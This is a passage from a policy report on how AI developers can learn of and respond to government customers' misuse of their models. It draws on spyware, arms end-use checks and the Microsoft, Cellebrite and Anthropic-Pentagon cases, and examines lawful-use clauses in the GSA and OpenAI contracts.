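Italian authorities gave a different account. The department that coordinates the intelligence services said it had rejected the offer on national security grounds because the check would have been too intrusive. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the services, reported that the services themselves had suspended and then ended the contract after an outcry in the press.

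COPASIR also did its own inspection. The logs were on the agencies' servers, where Paragon couldn't read them and, according to the committee, the agencies couldn't delete them. The committee found no evidence that the agencies had targeted Cancellato. It did find that they had spied, lawfully in its view, on activists who help migrants at sea. As part of the customer's own state, COPASIR could examine records that Paragon could not, but it judged them against Italian law and not against Paragon's rules.

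Spyware is easier to inspect than an AI model in two ways. Each spyware operation has a target, so an inspector can search the log for one phone number, whereas an AI log may contain millions of requests with no single field that identifies the person affected. Spyware may also leave traces on the victim's phone, which outsiders have used to challenge governments' denials. If an analyst uses an AI model to profile an activist, the activist has no such evidence and so may never make the complaint that would start an inspection.

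### End-use checks on American weapons

The United States also limits how foreign governments may use the weapons it supplies. Buyers agree to keep the weapons secure and not to use them for unauthorised purposes or pass them to others. Defense Department officials at US embassies check compliance through the Golden Sentry programme.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two kinds of check in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Officials must observe at least one American-supplied item each quarter, usually while on other business. For more sensitive weapons, every year they inspect storage sites and match serial numbers against an inventory. One official also checked whether the seals on missile containers were intact.

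These checks can reveal that a missile is missing, but not whom the buyer fired it at. GAO found in 2022 that the programme was "not designed to identify" violations of the rules on how weapons may be used, and recommended that the Defense Department examine whether it gave reasonable assurance of proper use. Two years later, officials said they were working with the State Department on a study. In a letter reproduced by Vote Smart, Senators Warren, Sanders and Lee quoted the Defense Department as saying it was "not feasible" to monitor how recipients use weapons in operations. The department cited the volume of weapons, too few staff, lack of access to combat areas and the danger to its personnel.

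Even the inventory checks have gaps. GAO's earlier report found that the department had missed some required checks because it lacked accurate data on which equipment needed them. The Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not properly overseen some of the most sensitive technology sent to Israel, the Dayton Daily News reported. Since 2022 the department has let foreign partners in hostile areas count their own inventory and report the result.

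By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations of all kinds. Its own officials detected many of them, but the foreign partners themselves reported 15, and another 12 came to light through news or social media. Some officials hesitated to report a problem because they feared damaging relations with the partner. A developer's staff could hesitate to report a large customer for the same reason.

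In one case, officials suspected a foreign partner of using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the State Department concluded that there was no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. An inspector of AI records would face the same difficulty if the acceptable-use policy were vague, even if the records were complete.

Inspecting models is harder than inspecting weapons in some ways and easier in others. A missile has a serial number and can be in only one place, while a customer with unprotected weights can copy a model without anything going missing from an inventory. The American government can threaten to withhold future weapons from a foreign buyer, but a developer has much less power over the customer when it wants to inspect its own government's systems. However, software can record every prompt a model receives, so a complete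 log would give an inspector evidence of purpose that counting missiles in a warehouse cannot provide.

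## Learning of a violation and responding to it

Few customers will hand over a complete log of what their staff asked a model to do. A developer without one has to rely on its own business records and on people who saw part of what happened. It often has to respond before it can be sure that anyone broke its acceptable-use policy.

### Evidence from records and from people

| Source | What it can show | Why it may not be enough |
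|---|---|---|
| Billing records | How much a customer used, when and where | They don't show the purpose |
| Support requests | An error, a sample prompt or a description of the task | The customer chooses what to send |
| Staff of an integrator or cloud company | Which customer or project used the model | Their employer wants to keep the customer |
| Whistleblowers | The purpose, the orders and sometimes documents | They may know only one part, and the developer may be unable to check it |
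| Journalists | An account that several sources support | They protect their sources, so the developer sees only what they publish |
| Victims | The harm, and sometimes traces on a device | They rarely know which model played a part, if any did |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, from people who dealt with it | They come after the harm and may not identify an account |

A customer would struggle to fake a bill it has already paid, but a whistleblower's account is harder to verify if the developer can't read the customer's content. The account becomes much stronger evidence when it includes a detail, such as a location or a date, that also appears in the developer's own records.

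Sometimes a customer reveals what it wants to do by asking permission. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies who wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Such a request is good evidence of what a customer intends, but it doesn't show what the customer does after the developer refuses.

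### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The fullest public example of a supplier investigating a customer without reading its content is Microsoft's investigation of how the Israeli military used its cloud storage and AI services. After news reports in early 2025 described the military's use of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the war in Gaza, the company assessed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It added that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, so its reviews did not cover those systems or the government cloud that the ministry gets from other companies.

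On August 6, The Guardian published a much more specific allegation from a joint investigation with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. It reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency similar to the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls. The Guardian's follow-up, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reported that the archive was as large as 8,000 terabytes and was stored in a data centre in the Netherlands. The project began after a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the unit's commander.

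Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On August 15 it announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. The reviewers used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open the ministry's content. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that this evidence supported parts of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

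Both reviews relied on Microsoft's internal material. The second probably succeeded because the investigators now knew which unit, country and type of data to look for.

Even so, the published evidence was circumstantial. A storage bill can show that a customer kept an enormous amount of data in the Netherlands, but not that the data consisted of phone calls. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found that Microsoft's products were helping carry out mass surveillance, which goes further than Microsoft's own statement. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that no one examined the contents of the data. Microsoft partly made up for this by asking the customer. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the ministry had an opportunity to provide information showing that its use of the disabled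 services followed the terms. Microsoft has not reported restoring the services.

Microsoft could act on incomplete evidence because the services ran on its own machines. But Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, well over a month before Microsoft announced the cut-off. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. The surveillance may therefore have continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

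In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office was leaving after company investigators examined the office's work with the ministry. They were looking into a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. If true, this may help explain why the first review, which relied partly on employee interviews, found nothing. Microsoft declined to comment on the report.

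Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, also cited estimates that Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. The ministry and Microsoft were reportedly still interested in renewing their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

Microsoft announced the end of its inquiry on June 4, 2026, with its factual findings unchanged (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). The company promised a more effective human rights review before it signs national security contracts. Employees can now report suspected misuse anonymously through a channel called Trusted Technology Review. Microsoft is also changing how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. These employees may be the only people at the company who know what a military customer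 is doing, and secrecy rules may forbid them from telling their managers.

### Cellebrite's customers in Serbia

Cellebrite sells equipment that lets police copy data from phones, even without the passcode. In December 2024, Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence agencies had used it outside any lawful process on the phones of activists and journalists, which in some cases let them infect the phones with spyware.

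Cellebrite (2024) responded on December 16 that it was investigating and might end its relationship with the agencies involved. On February 25, 2025, it announced that it had stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products. It did not name them, describe what it had found or explain how it had stopped them.

In Amnesty International's *Cellebrite halts product use in Serbia following Amnesty surveillance report* (2025), the head of its Security Lab called the withdrawal of licences a critical first step. He wanted Cellebrite to overhaul its customer checks before reinstating anyone. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Amnesty also found at least two cases of misuse beyond those in its report and took them as a sign that the practice remained widespread.

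Cellebrite already had an ethics committee and annual reviews of the countries it sold to, and it had withdrawn from more than 60 of them. Its public account of the Serbian case nevertheless begins with an outside organisation's findings. A person whose phone the police have taken knows about it and can have the phone examined, which helps outsiders detect misuse in a way that would often be impossible with an AI model.

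### The question about the Venezuela raid

A developer that suspects misuse may want to ask what happened. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon includes an example, although neither side claims that the use in question broke Anthropic's policy.

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials monitoring the operation had Claude on their screens through a platform made by Palantir, a data-analysis company and defence contractor. Albergotti doubts that the model played any meaningful part in the capture.

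According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive soon afterwards, during a regular check-in between the companies. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said that Anthropic had asked whether Claude was used in the raid, and claimed the question implied that Anthropic might disapprove because people had been shot.

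Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic, later said on a podcast that this alarmed him because a guardrail or refusal could stop the software during the next operation and leave troops at risk (Fortune, 2026). He raised the concern with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

Anthropic disputed this account. In Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the department or, outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters", with partners such as Palantir. A spokesman also told Albergotti that the account of the exchange was "false".

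The denial does not rule out that someone at Anthropic asked about the raid during a technical meeting, and Fortune reported that the company had described the inquiry as routine. The Pentagon's version is weak evidence of disapproval, because it depends on one executive's interpretation of a conversation and reporters heard it from officials who were in a dispute with Anthropic.

In a memo justifying the government's penalties against Anthropic, Michael wrote that the company's leaders had questioned a use that was "clearly permitted" under its agreement with the prime contractor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the record did not show whether the question concerned Claude's ability to do the work, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. No one disputed that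 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department before it imposed the penalties that the company had no objection.

The question was only one cause of the rupture. The two sides had been arguing over contract terms since the autumn, and Michael's memo listed the question last among its complaints. Still, the department used the question to help justify designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The district court ruled against the government, but in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

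The episode also suggests that an integrator may be a poor source of information about its customers. Palantir, which on principle doesn't try to control how the US government uses its technology, reported Anthropic's question to the customer. A developer could reduce the risk of a similar misunderstanding by agreeing on a procedure for such questions before delivery. The contract could name who may ask and answer them, set out what an answer must cover, and state that a question is neither an objection nor a threat to the service.

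### Inquiries, warnings and withheld versions

An inquiry can work even if the model is installed on a closed network, because it only requires someone willing to answer. It doesn't interrupt innocent users' work, and even an unusual bill is enough to justify one. But it alerts a customer with something to hide, as The Guardian's article may have alerted Unit 8200. In the same message, the developer should ask the customer to preserve its records and, if the software keeps a tamper-evident log, to send the log's latest signed hash.

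The developer can warn the customer that a particular use breaks the policy and has to stop. This may be enough if the customer's managers didn't know about the use. For example, if an analyst at the security consultancy were profiling activists for a private client, the firm might end the work as soon as it found out. Managers who approved the use can ignore the warning, because it has no technical effect on an installed model. Innocent users lose nothing unless the customer responds by restricting everyone. However, a mistaken warning is a false accusation, so the developer needs some evidence of the use's purpose before sending one.

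Withholding new versions or technical support puts more pressure on a customer, but the pressure builds slowly because the installed model keeps working as before and loses value only as better models appear elsewhere. The threat is strongest when competitors' models are behind. During the 2026 dispute, an administration official conceded to Axios that the military would have difficulty replacing Claude quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government applications.

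When a developer responds to a violation by withholding model updates, all of the customer's users miss the improvements, including those who followed the rules. Withholding an update can also make misuse easier. Claude Gov's safeguards could change only when the government accepted a replacement model, so refusing to supply one would have left any known weakness in place. A developer that ships its filter separately can avoid this by withholding more capable models while still sending filter updates and security fixes.

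### Suspension

Suspending a hosted service takes effect immediately. On the customer's own machines, a suspension works only if the model is sealed and its software has to renew permission to run. Even then, the model keeps working until the current permission expires, so a customer that renewed a 30-day permission yesterday can use the model for another 29 days.

The harm to innocent users depends on how precisely the developer can target the suspension. Microsoft, for example, disabled particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. When an integrator's users share one account, the developer should first ask the integrator to block the user who broke the policy, and suspend the whole account only if the integrator refuses.

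Cutting off a customer in the middle of dangerous work could get people killed, which Michael said he feared could happen with Claude. As a precedent, Albergotti mentions that Elon Musk reportedly cut off Starlink satellite internet during a Ukrainian military operation because he feared escalation. Advance notice would make a suspension safer, but it would also give a violator time to finish the job or move elsewhere. Some customers negotiate protection against being cut off. According to Globes, Amazon and Google are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel their agreements with the Israeli government.

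Microsoft and Cellebrite both suspended customers after investigating specific allegations from outsiders. Neither company published proof that would settle the matter in court. That standard of evidence seems reasonable for a narrow, reversible suspension, especially if the customer can reply, but it would be too low for permanently removing a model that a hospital or an army depends on.

### Termination and the government's power to keep a model

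Termination ends the customer's right to use the model, but an installed copy runs until someone deletes it. Deletion permanently takes the tool away from all of the customer's users, including those who did nothing wrong. If the customer secretly keeps a copy, the developer may be worse off than before, because usage reports and audits usually end with the contract. The contract should therefore preserve the developer's right to inspect until the customer proves that it deleted the model, though deletion is hard to prove if the weights are unprotected.

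A government may also refuse to let the developer withdraw its model. The Washington Post reported that US military commanders had become very dependent on Claude, and that if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Tillipman cites this reporting and concludes that termination may not be an option for developers in national security work.

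Hegseth had already threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. At a meeting on February 24, he told the company to accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US government direct private companies' production for national defence. In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026), Albergotti predicted that the government would probably invoke the act, but noted that Anthropic might argue in court that it doesn't apply to software.

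On February 27, President Trump instead ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that time. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Defense Department move off Claude if it wanted another supplier.

Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, so the government would not have needed special powers to keep the installed copy running. It might have needed them to get a newer model or technical help, or to make a cloud company keep serving Claude after Anthropic withdrew permission.

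### Lawsuits

Unlike a warning or suspension, a lawsuit can force a customer to produce its records, but it takes much longer. A court could order a customer to stop a particular use or delete a model, but on a closed network the customer's staff would have to carry out the order. Innocent users are unaffected unless the court orders the customer to stop using the model altogether.

Suing the US government over a breach is less promising still. According to Tillipman, a supplier under an ordinary federal procurement contract must typically keep performing while a dispute continues, and the remedy is usually money. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard system for resolving contract disputes. The developer then has only the dispute procedures and termination rights it negotiated, subject to federal law. A ruling may come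 months or years too late to prevent the disputed use.

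## Exceptions and lawful-use clauses for governments

A developer has no violation to respond to if its contract allows the use. Governments often want to do things that an ordinary acceptable-use policy forbids, such as planning cyberattacks, and they have more power than most customers to negotiate permission. They also negotiate over what the model will refuse and whether the supplier can cut them off.

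### Four kinds of exception

| Exception | What changes | What the developer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored exception | Particular agencies may carry out named uses | Every other ban in its policy |
| Lawful-use clause | The government may do anything the law allows | Any specific bans it negotiates into the contract |
| Permissive model | The model refuses fewer requests | Its policy, as a written rule |
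| No-suspension term | The supplier may not cut off service | Its policy, without its main means of enforcing it |

Anthropic's usage policy lets it tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Its first exceptions, announced in June 2024, allowed selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns. Anthropic kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the version of the terms that the Defense Department's platform partners had accepted also allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had agreed to each addition, and the policy's other prohibitions still applied.

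A lawful-use clause reverses that default. Suppose an agency wants to buy phone-location data from a broker and have a model work out which Americans attended a protest. The agency would have to ask the developer to add that use under a tailored exception, but under a lawful-use clause it would only need its own lawyers to conclude that the work was legal.

Claude Gov is an example of a permissive model. When Anthropic introduced the Claude Gov models in June 2025, the company said they refuse less when handling classified information. Some caution about secret documents makes sense in a commercial model, since most people who paste one in shouldn't have it, but intelligence analysts read them routinely. Retraining a model this way doesn't change what the contract allows. The disputed wording about "minimal refusal rates" in OpenAI's contract papers would also have called for a permissive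 model.

The best-known no-suspension term is in Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Israel's government signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. In October 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based on leaked Israeli government documents, that neither company may suspend or withdraw a government body's access, even if that body breaks the company's terms of service. A company that did so would reportedly face financial penalties. Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection because they feared that employees, shareholders or activists would press the companies to leave.

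Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. This is compatible with the reporting, because Google could have those rules and still have given up the right to cut off a customer for breaking them. The full contract isn't public, so outsiders can't check it for exceptions. If the reporting is right, Google and Amazon would breach their contract if they disabled the defence ministry's subscriptions as Microsoft did. This restriction matters more because Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon.

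A government may need more than one of these exceptions to get what it wants, because a model can still refuse a use that a lawful-use clause allows, and a forbidden use remains forbidden even if a permissive model will carry it out. If a government obtained a lawful-use clause, a permissive model and a no-suspension term, the developer could no longer invoke a rule, rely on the model to refuse or withdraw the service.

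### The Defense Secretary's order of January 9, 2026

The Department of War (2026) moved away from tailored exceptions in a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9. Most of it is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of public release, and told senior officials that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

The memorandum required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The memorandum doesn't define "lawful" or provide for anyone outside the department to decide what is lawful.

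Tillipman reads the phrase about constraints as covering technical limits as well as contract terms, so that a model trained to refuse a lawful request would also be unacceptable. The wording supports that reading but doesn't require it, because a "usage policy" is normally a document, and a department that wanted to remove only written restrictions could have used the same words.

The order also covers models supplied through an integrator, since it applies to any contract "through which" the department procures AI. An integrator may promise the department every lawful use while its own licence from the developer forbids some of them. If an officer then asks for a forbidden use, the integrator must break one of the two contracts. It can avoid this only by getting the developer to loosen the licence first, so the department's clause also puts pressure on developers that have no direct contract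 with the department.

Anthropic had contracts of both kinds. When it refused to give up two of its restrictions, the government penalized it, which led to litigation over the penalties. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on February 27, hours after Hegseth announced the action against Anthropic.

### The classified-network agreements of May 1

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover the department's two highest security levels for cloud computing, including the one for top secret information. The department did not make clear which of the companies already had authorisation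 to operate there.

Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said that one supplier had proved unwilling to work on the department's terms, so the department had signed up several suppliers of proprietary and open-source models. The open-source models matter for enforcement because the department can run and alter them without the developer's help. A single company that objected to a use could do less to prevent it, because the department had alternatives.

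The phrase "lawful operational use" comes from a press release, and the underlying contracts could contain further limits. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September, drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, many of them heavily redacted. OpenAI's papers from February 27 include a section called "System Oversight", which the government fully redacted. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that either company accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet produced their classified-network contracts.

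The same papers show that developers could also learn about military uses through briefings. Under prototype contracts signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, the department could brief all four companies on its operational missions, and the companies would give it advice, training and forecasts of risk. A developer might learn more about the purpose of a use from a briefing than from any usage report. However, the department decides what to include, and the stated aim of the briefings is to help the companies develop their technology, so a developer shouldn't expect to learn of a violation from them.

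### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the US government, proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies in March 2026. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing to produce an output because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting terms set by the supplier.

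The draft's ban on refusals would not have required suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights. If a filter blocked a CDC scientist's question about pathogens, the supplier would probably have had to switch off the filter for that agency, but if the model itself then declined to answer, the supplier would not have had to change it. The draft would have removed filters, the safeguard that developers can update most easily.

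GSA also wanted "eyes off" handling of government data. The supplier's staff would be allowed to read prompts and outputs only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government would see a log of each time they did. Investigating a suspected breach of an acceptable-use policy doesn't clearly fall under either purpose, so even a developer that hosted the model on its own servers might have had no right to read a flagged conversation.

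After industry objected, GSA published a revision in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work set out in each contract or order. The revision also dropped the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. An agency that bought a model to summarise benefit claims could no longer rely on the clause to track the claimants with it.

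GSA issued a final version in late September, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). It officially took effect on October 19, but contracting officers could use it immediately and could add it to existing contracts. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual purchasing rules that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or writes it into the regulations. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

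Will describes many changes since the June draft, but not a return of the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. The final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. How much of an acceptable-use policy still applies will depend on what counts as a conflict. The clause would probably override a ban on a use that the contract specifically calls for, but the supplier would have a good argument that a ban on something outside the contract's scope still applies, because there is no conflict.

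Another provision requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. So civilian agencies want to know when safeguards weaken, whereas Hegseth's memorandum treats suppliers' restrictions as an obstacle.

The clause also defines "government usage context" as information that exists because the government used the model and that reveals how it works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A detailed usage report could easily meet that definition. If an agency opened 300 new accounts and their searches tripled in a week, a reader might infer from those figures alone that it had begun an investigation. A developer that wants usage reports from a civilian agency should therefore get written permission for each field in them.

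### What OpenAI's contract permits and forbids

OpenAI has published more of its military contract than its competitors have. OpenAI says it has three red lines and that the contract protects all of them. The published terms are narrower than the red lines:

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract term | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
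| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance | Information about Americans that the model produces incidentally |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model may not take over decisions for which the same rules require human approval | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

These limits qualify a general permission to use the system for "all lawful purposes". For weapons and automated decisions, the contract mostly repeats duties that the department already has. This has some value because it makes those duties promises to OpenAI, which could end the contract if the department broke them. But if the government's rules allow a weapon to select targets without human control, the weapons term doesn't forbid using OpenAI's model to direct it. OpenAI then has to rely on its technical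 safeguards and its decision to supply models only through the cloud.

According to Tillipman, OpenAI and the department negotiated the agreement in only a few days, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that it was "rushed". Users organised a boycott, and hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic. On March 2, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced that the department had accepted additional language on surveillance. The department will not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it understands this to rule out deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

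The sentence about purchased data is the best evidence for OpenAI's side. US agencies have bought information from data brokers that they might otherwise have needed a warrant to collect, and the legality of this is disputed. Most of the published terms refer back to existing law, but this one names a specific practice and records the department's understanding that the contract prohibits it. The agency that wanted to identify protesters from location data would struggle to argue that the contract allowed it.

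Tillipman sees a weakness in the new language's opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", which could merely reinforce the ban or could limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. She thinks the contract's structure favours the second reading, since its other limits also depend on laws and policies that the department interprets.

Her other concern is the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer, and the model returns detailed profiles of 40 Americans. The analyst was investigating the dealer, so the department could say it had not intentionally surveilled anyone in the United States. A later request for more about those 40 people would look deliberate, but the first profiles would already exist. To cover such cases, the contract would need to define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable by-products, or require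 special handling of them.

### Whether the contract freezes the law

If a limit depends on the government's rules, it weakens when the government relaxes them. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies in force at signing, so the department would have to keep following those standards even if it later relaxed them. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) addressed this claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* within days of the agreement.

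The published text clearly supports OpenAI's position that the contract freezes current rules in place for only one document, the department's directive on autonomous weapons. The contract cites that directive by its date, January 25, 2023, and requires the testing it calls for, so a looser directive issued later would not obviously replace it. The term on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 has a year in its name, but Congress has amended it many times, and lawyers normally use that name for the current version. "Applicable law" also usually means the law in force when someone acts. OpenAI may have a general clause that freezes all of these, but it hasn't published one, and Tillipman notes that the public can't judge how the freeze works without the full agreement.

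The department might not even need to change its policies, because Hegseth's memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statutes. The memorandum listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to rapid deployment. The board belongs to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. If it waived a testing rule for a particular weapon, OpenAI could argue that the contract had made the rule binding separately, and the department could reply that its policy had always allowed waivers. Someone would then have to decide who was right, probably after the weapon was in use.

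### Intelligence agencies and OpenAI's staff

OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the company's services without a new agreement. This exclusion is easier to enforce than a ban on a purpose, because it depends on who holds an account rather than why someone typed a prompt. However, it doesn't appear in the contract language that OpenAI quoted. It also leaves room for intelligence work elsewhere in the department. Military commands have their own intelligence staff, and the contract's separate paragraph on "intelligence activities" would have little purpose if the exclusion covered all such work.

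OpenAI also relies on engineers and safety researchers with security clearances. According to contract papers that The Intercept obtained, the engineers' job is to help government employees install and use the system, if necessary at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. They might well notice a forbidden use, but their assigned role is to make the system work for the customer, and the published terms give them no power to stop anything. Altman reportedly told staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The engineers can still report a concern to colleagues with clearance, and OpenAI can raise it with the department.

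The main disagreement is over who decides what the contract's words mean. Tillipman writes that Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by law and department policy. She thinks the government preferred OpenAI's version because no supplier could disable the system during an operation. Under that version, the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment", and a supplier that disagrees can do little until afterwards.

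OpenAI's best reply is that its technical safeguards operate while the system is being used and don't depend on how anyone interprets the contract. Tillipman agrees that they may be its most meaningful protection, but asks which term prevails if they block a lawful use. The published clauses don't settle this. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over the safeguards, while the department can point to its right to use the system for all lawful purposes. Until the two sides publish or test a rule for that case, OpenAI's confidence that its red lines will hold depends partly on the department's willingness to accept refusals.

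### Who should decide what is acceptable

The first argument for leaving these decisions to elected governments is accountability. Voters can remove a president or a legislator, but they can't remove a chief executive who overrules a lawful military decision. The second is that companies are badly placed to judge many military decisions because they lack the secret information on which those decisions depend. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he said that he did not know.

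There are also practical reasons for lawful-use clauses. With eight suppliers on classified networks, one company's policy might allow an operation that another's forbids, and a commander would have to keep track of which model could be used for what. A supplier could also endanger troops by withdrawing a tool during an operation. Limits that continue after a sale have precedent, since the United States restricts how foreign buyers use American weapons, but those limits are set by a government answerable to voters.

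This argument is weaker when no elected body has considered the use. Congress has passed no law on many things models can now do, so their legality may depend on an opinion that government lawyers write in secret. Tillipman takes democratic accountability seriously but still objects to lawful-use clauses, because she wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions. Her criticism also applies to suppliers' red lines, because a private contract is a poor place to settle the rules for surveillance, whichever side wins the negotiation.

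One argument for letting suppliers refuse is ordinary commercial freedom. If a company declines to sell a product for one purpose, the government can still buy another, build its own or ask Congress for a law. Another argument is that developers know a great deal about how their models fail. Whether a model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is an engineering question, and a weapon that is lawful to use can still be too unreliable to use. Similarly, an aircraft maker would be right to refuse to certify a manoeuvre that might tear off the wings, whatever the customer's legal authority.

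The law may also have depended on practical limits that no longer exist. If an analyst needs two hours to compile a profile of one person from purchased data, profiling 10,000 people would take about ten years of full-time work. Few agencies would try it, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A model could do the work in days. Each step might be as legal as before, but people would no longer be protected by the amount of work required. If a developer waits for Congress to update the law, it will have helped build the profiling system in the meantime.

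A developer's expertise gives its opinion special weight on whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, but not on how much surveillance a society should accept. Like anyone else, a company can decline to take part in surveillance, but it has no special claim to decide the question for others. Its refusal may also prevent little if a competitor agrees to do the work. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

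The number of suppliers affects both arguments. When Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, a refusal by Anthropic came close to a veto, which made the government's objection more serious. Now that the department has agreements with eight other companies, it can lose one supplier without losing the capability. This makes it easier to justify letting a company refuse, but a refusal will also achieve less.

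The two principles conflict less before a contract is signed than after delivery. A government can accept that a company won't sell for certain purposes, and a company can accept that it shouldn't interrupt an operation. They could write specific bans into the contract, give the developer no way to shut down the model remotely, and send disputes to a security-cleared official outside the department. Claude Gov already had the first two features. The Pentagon rejected the idea that a supplier's restrictions could go further than the law, and no dispute procedure would resolve that disagreement.

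### Proposals in Congress

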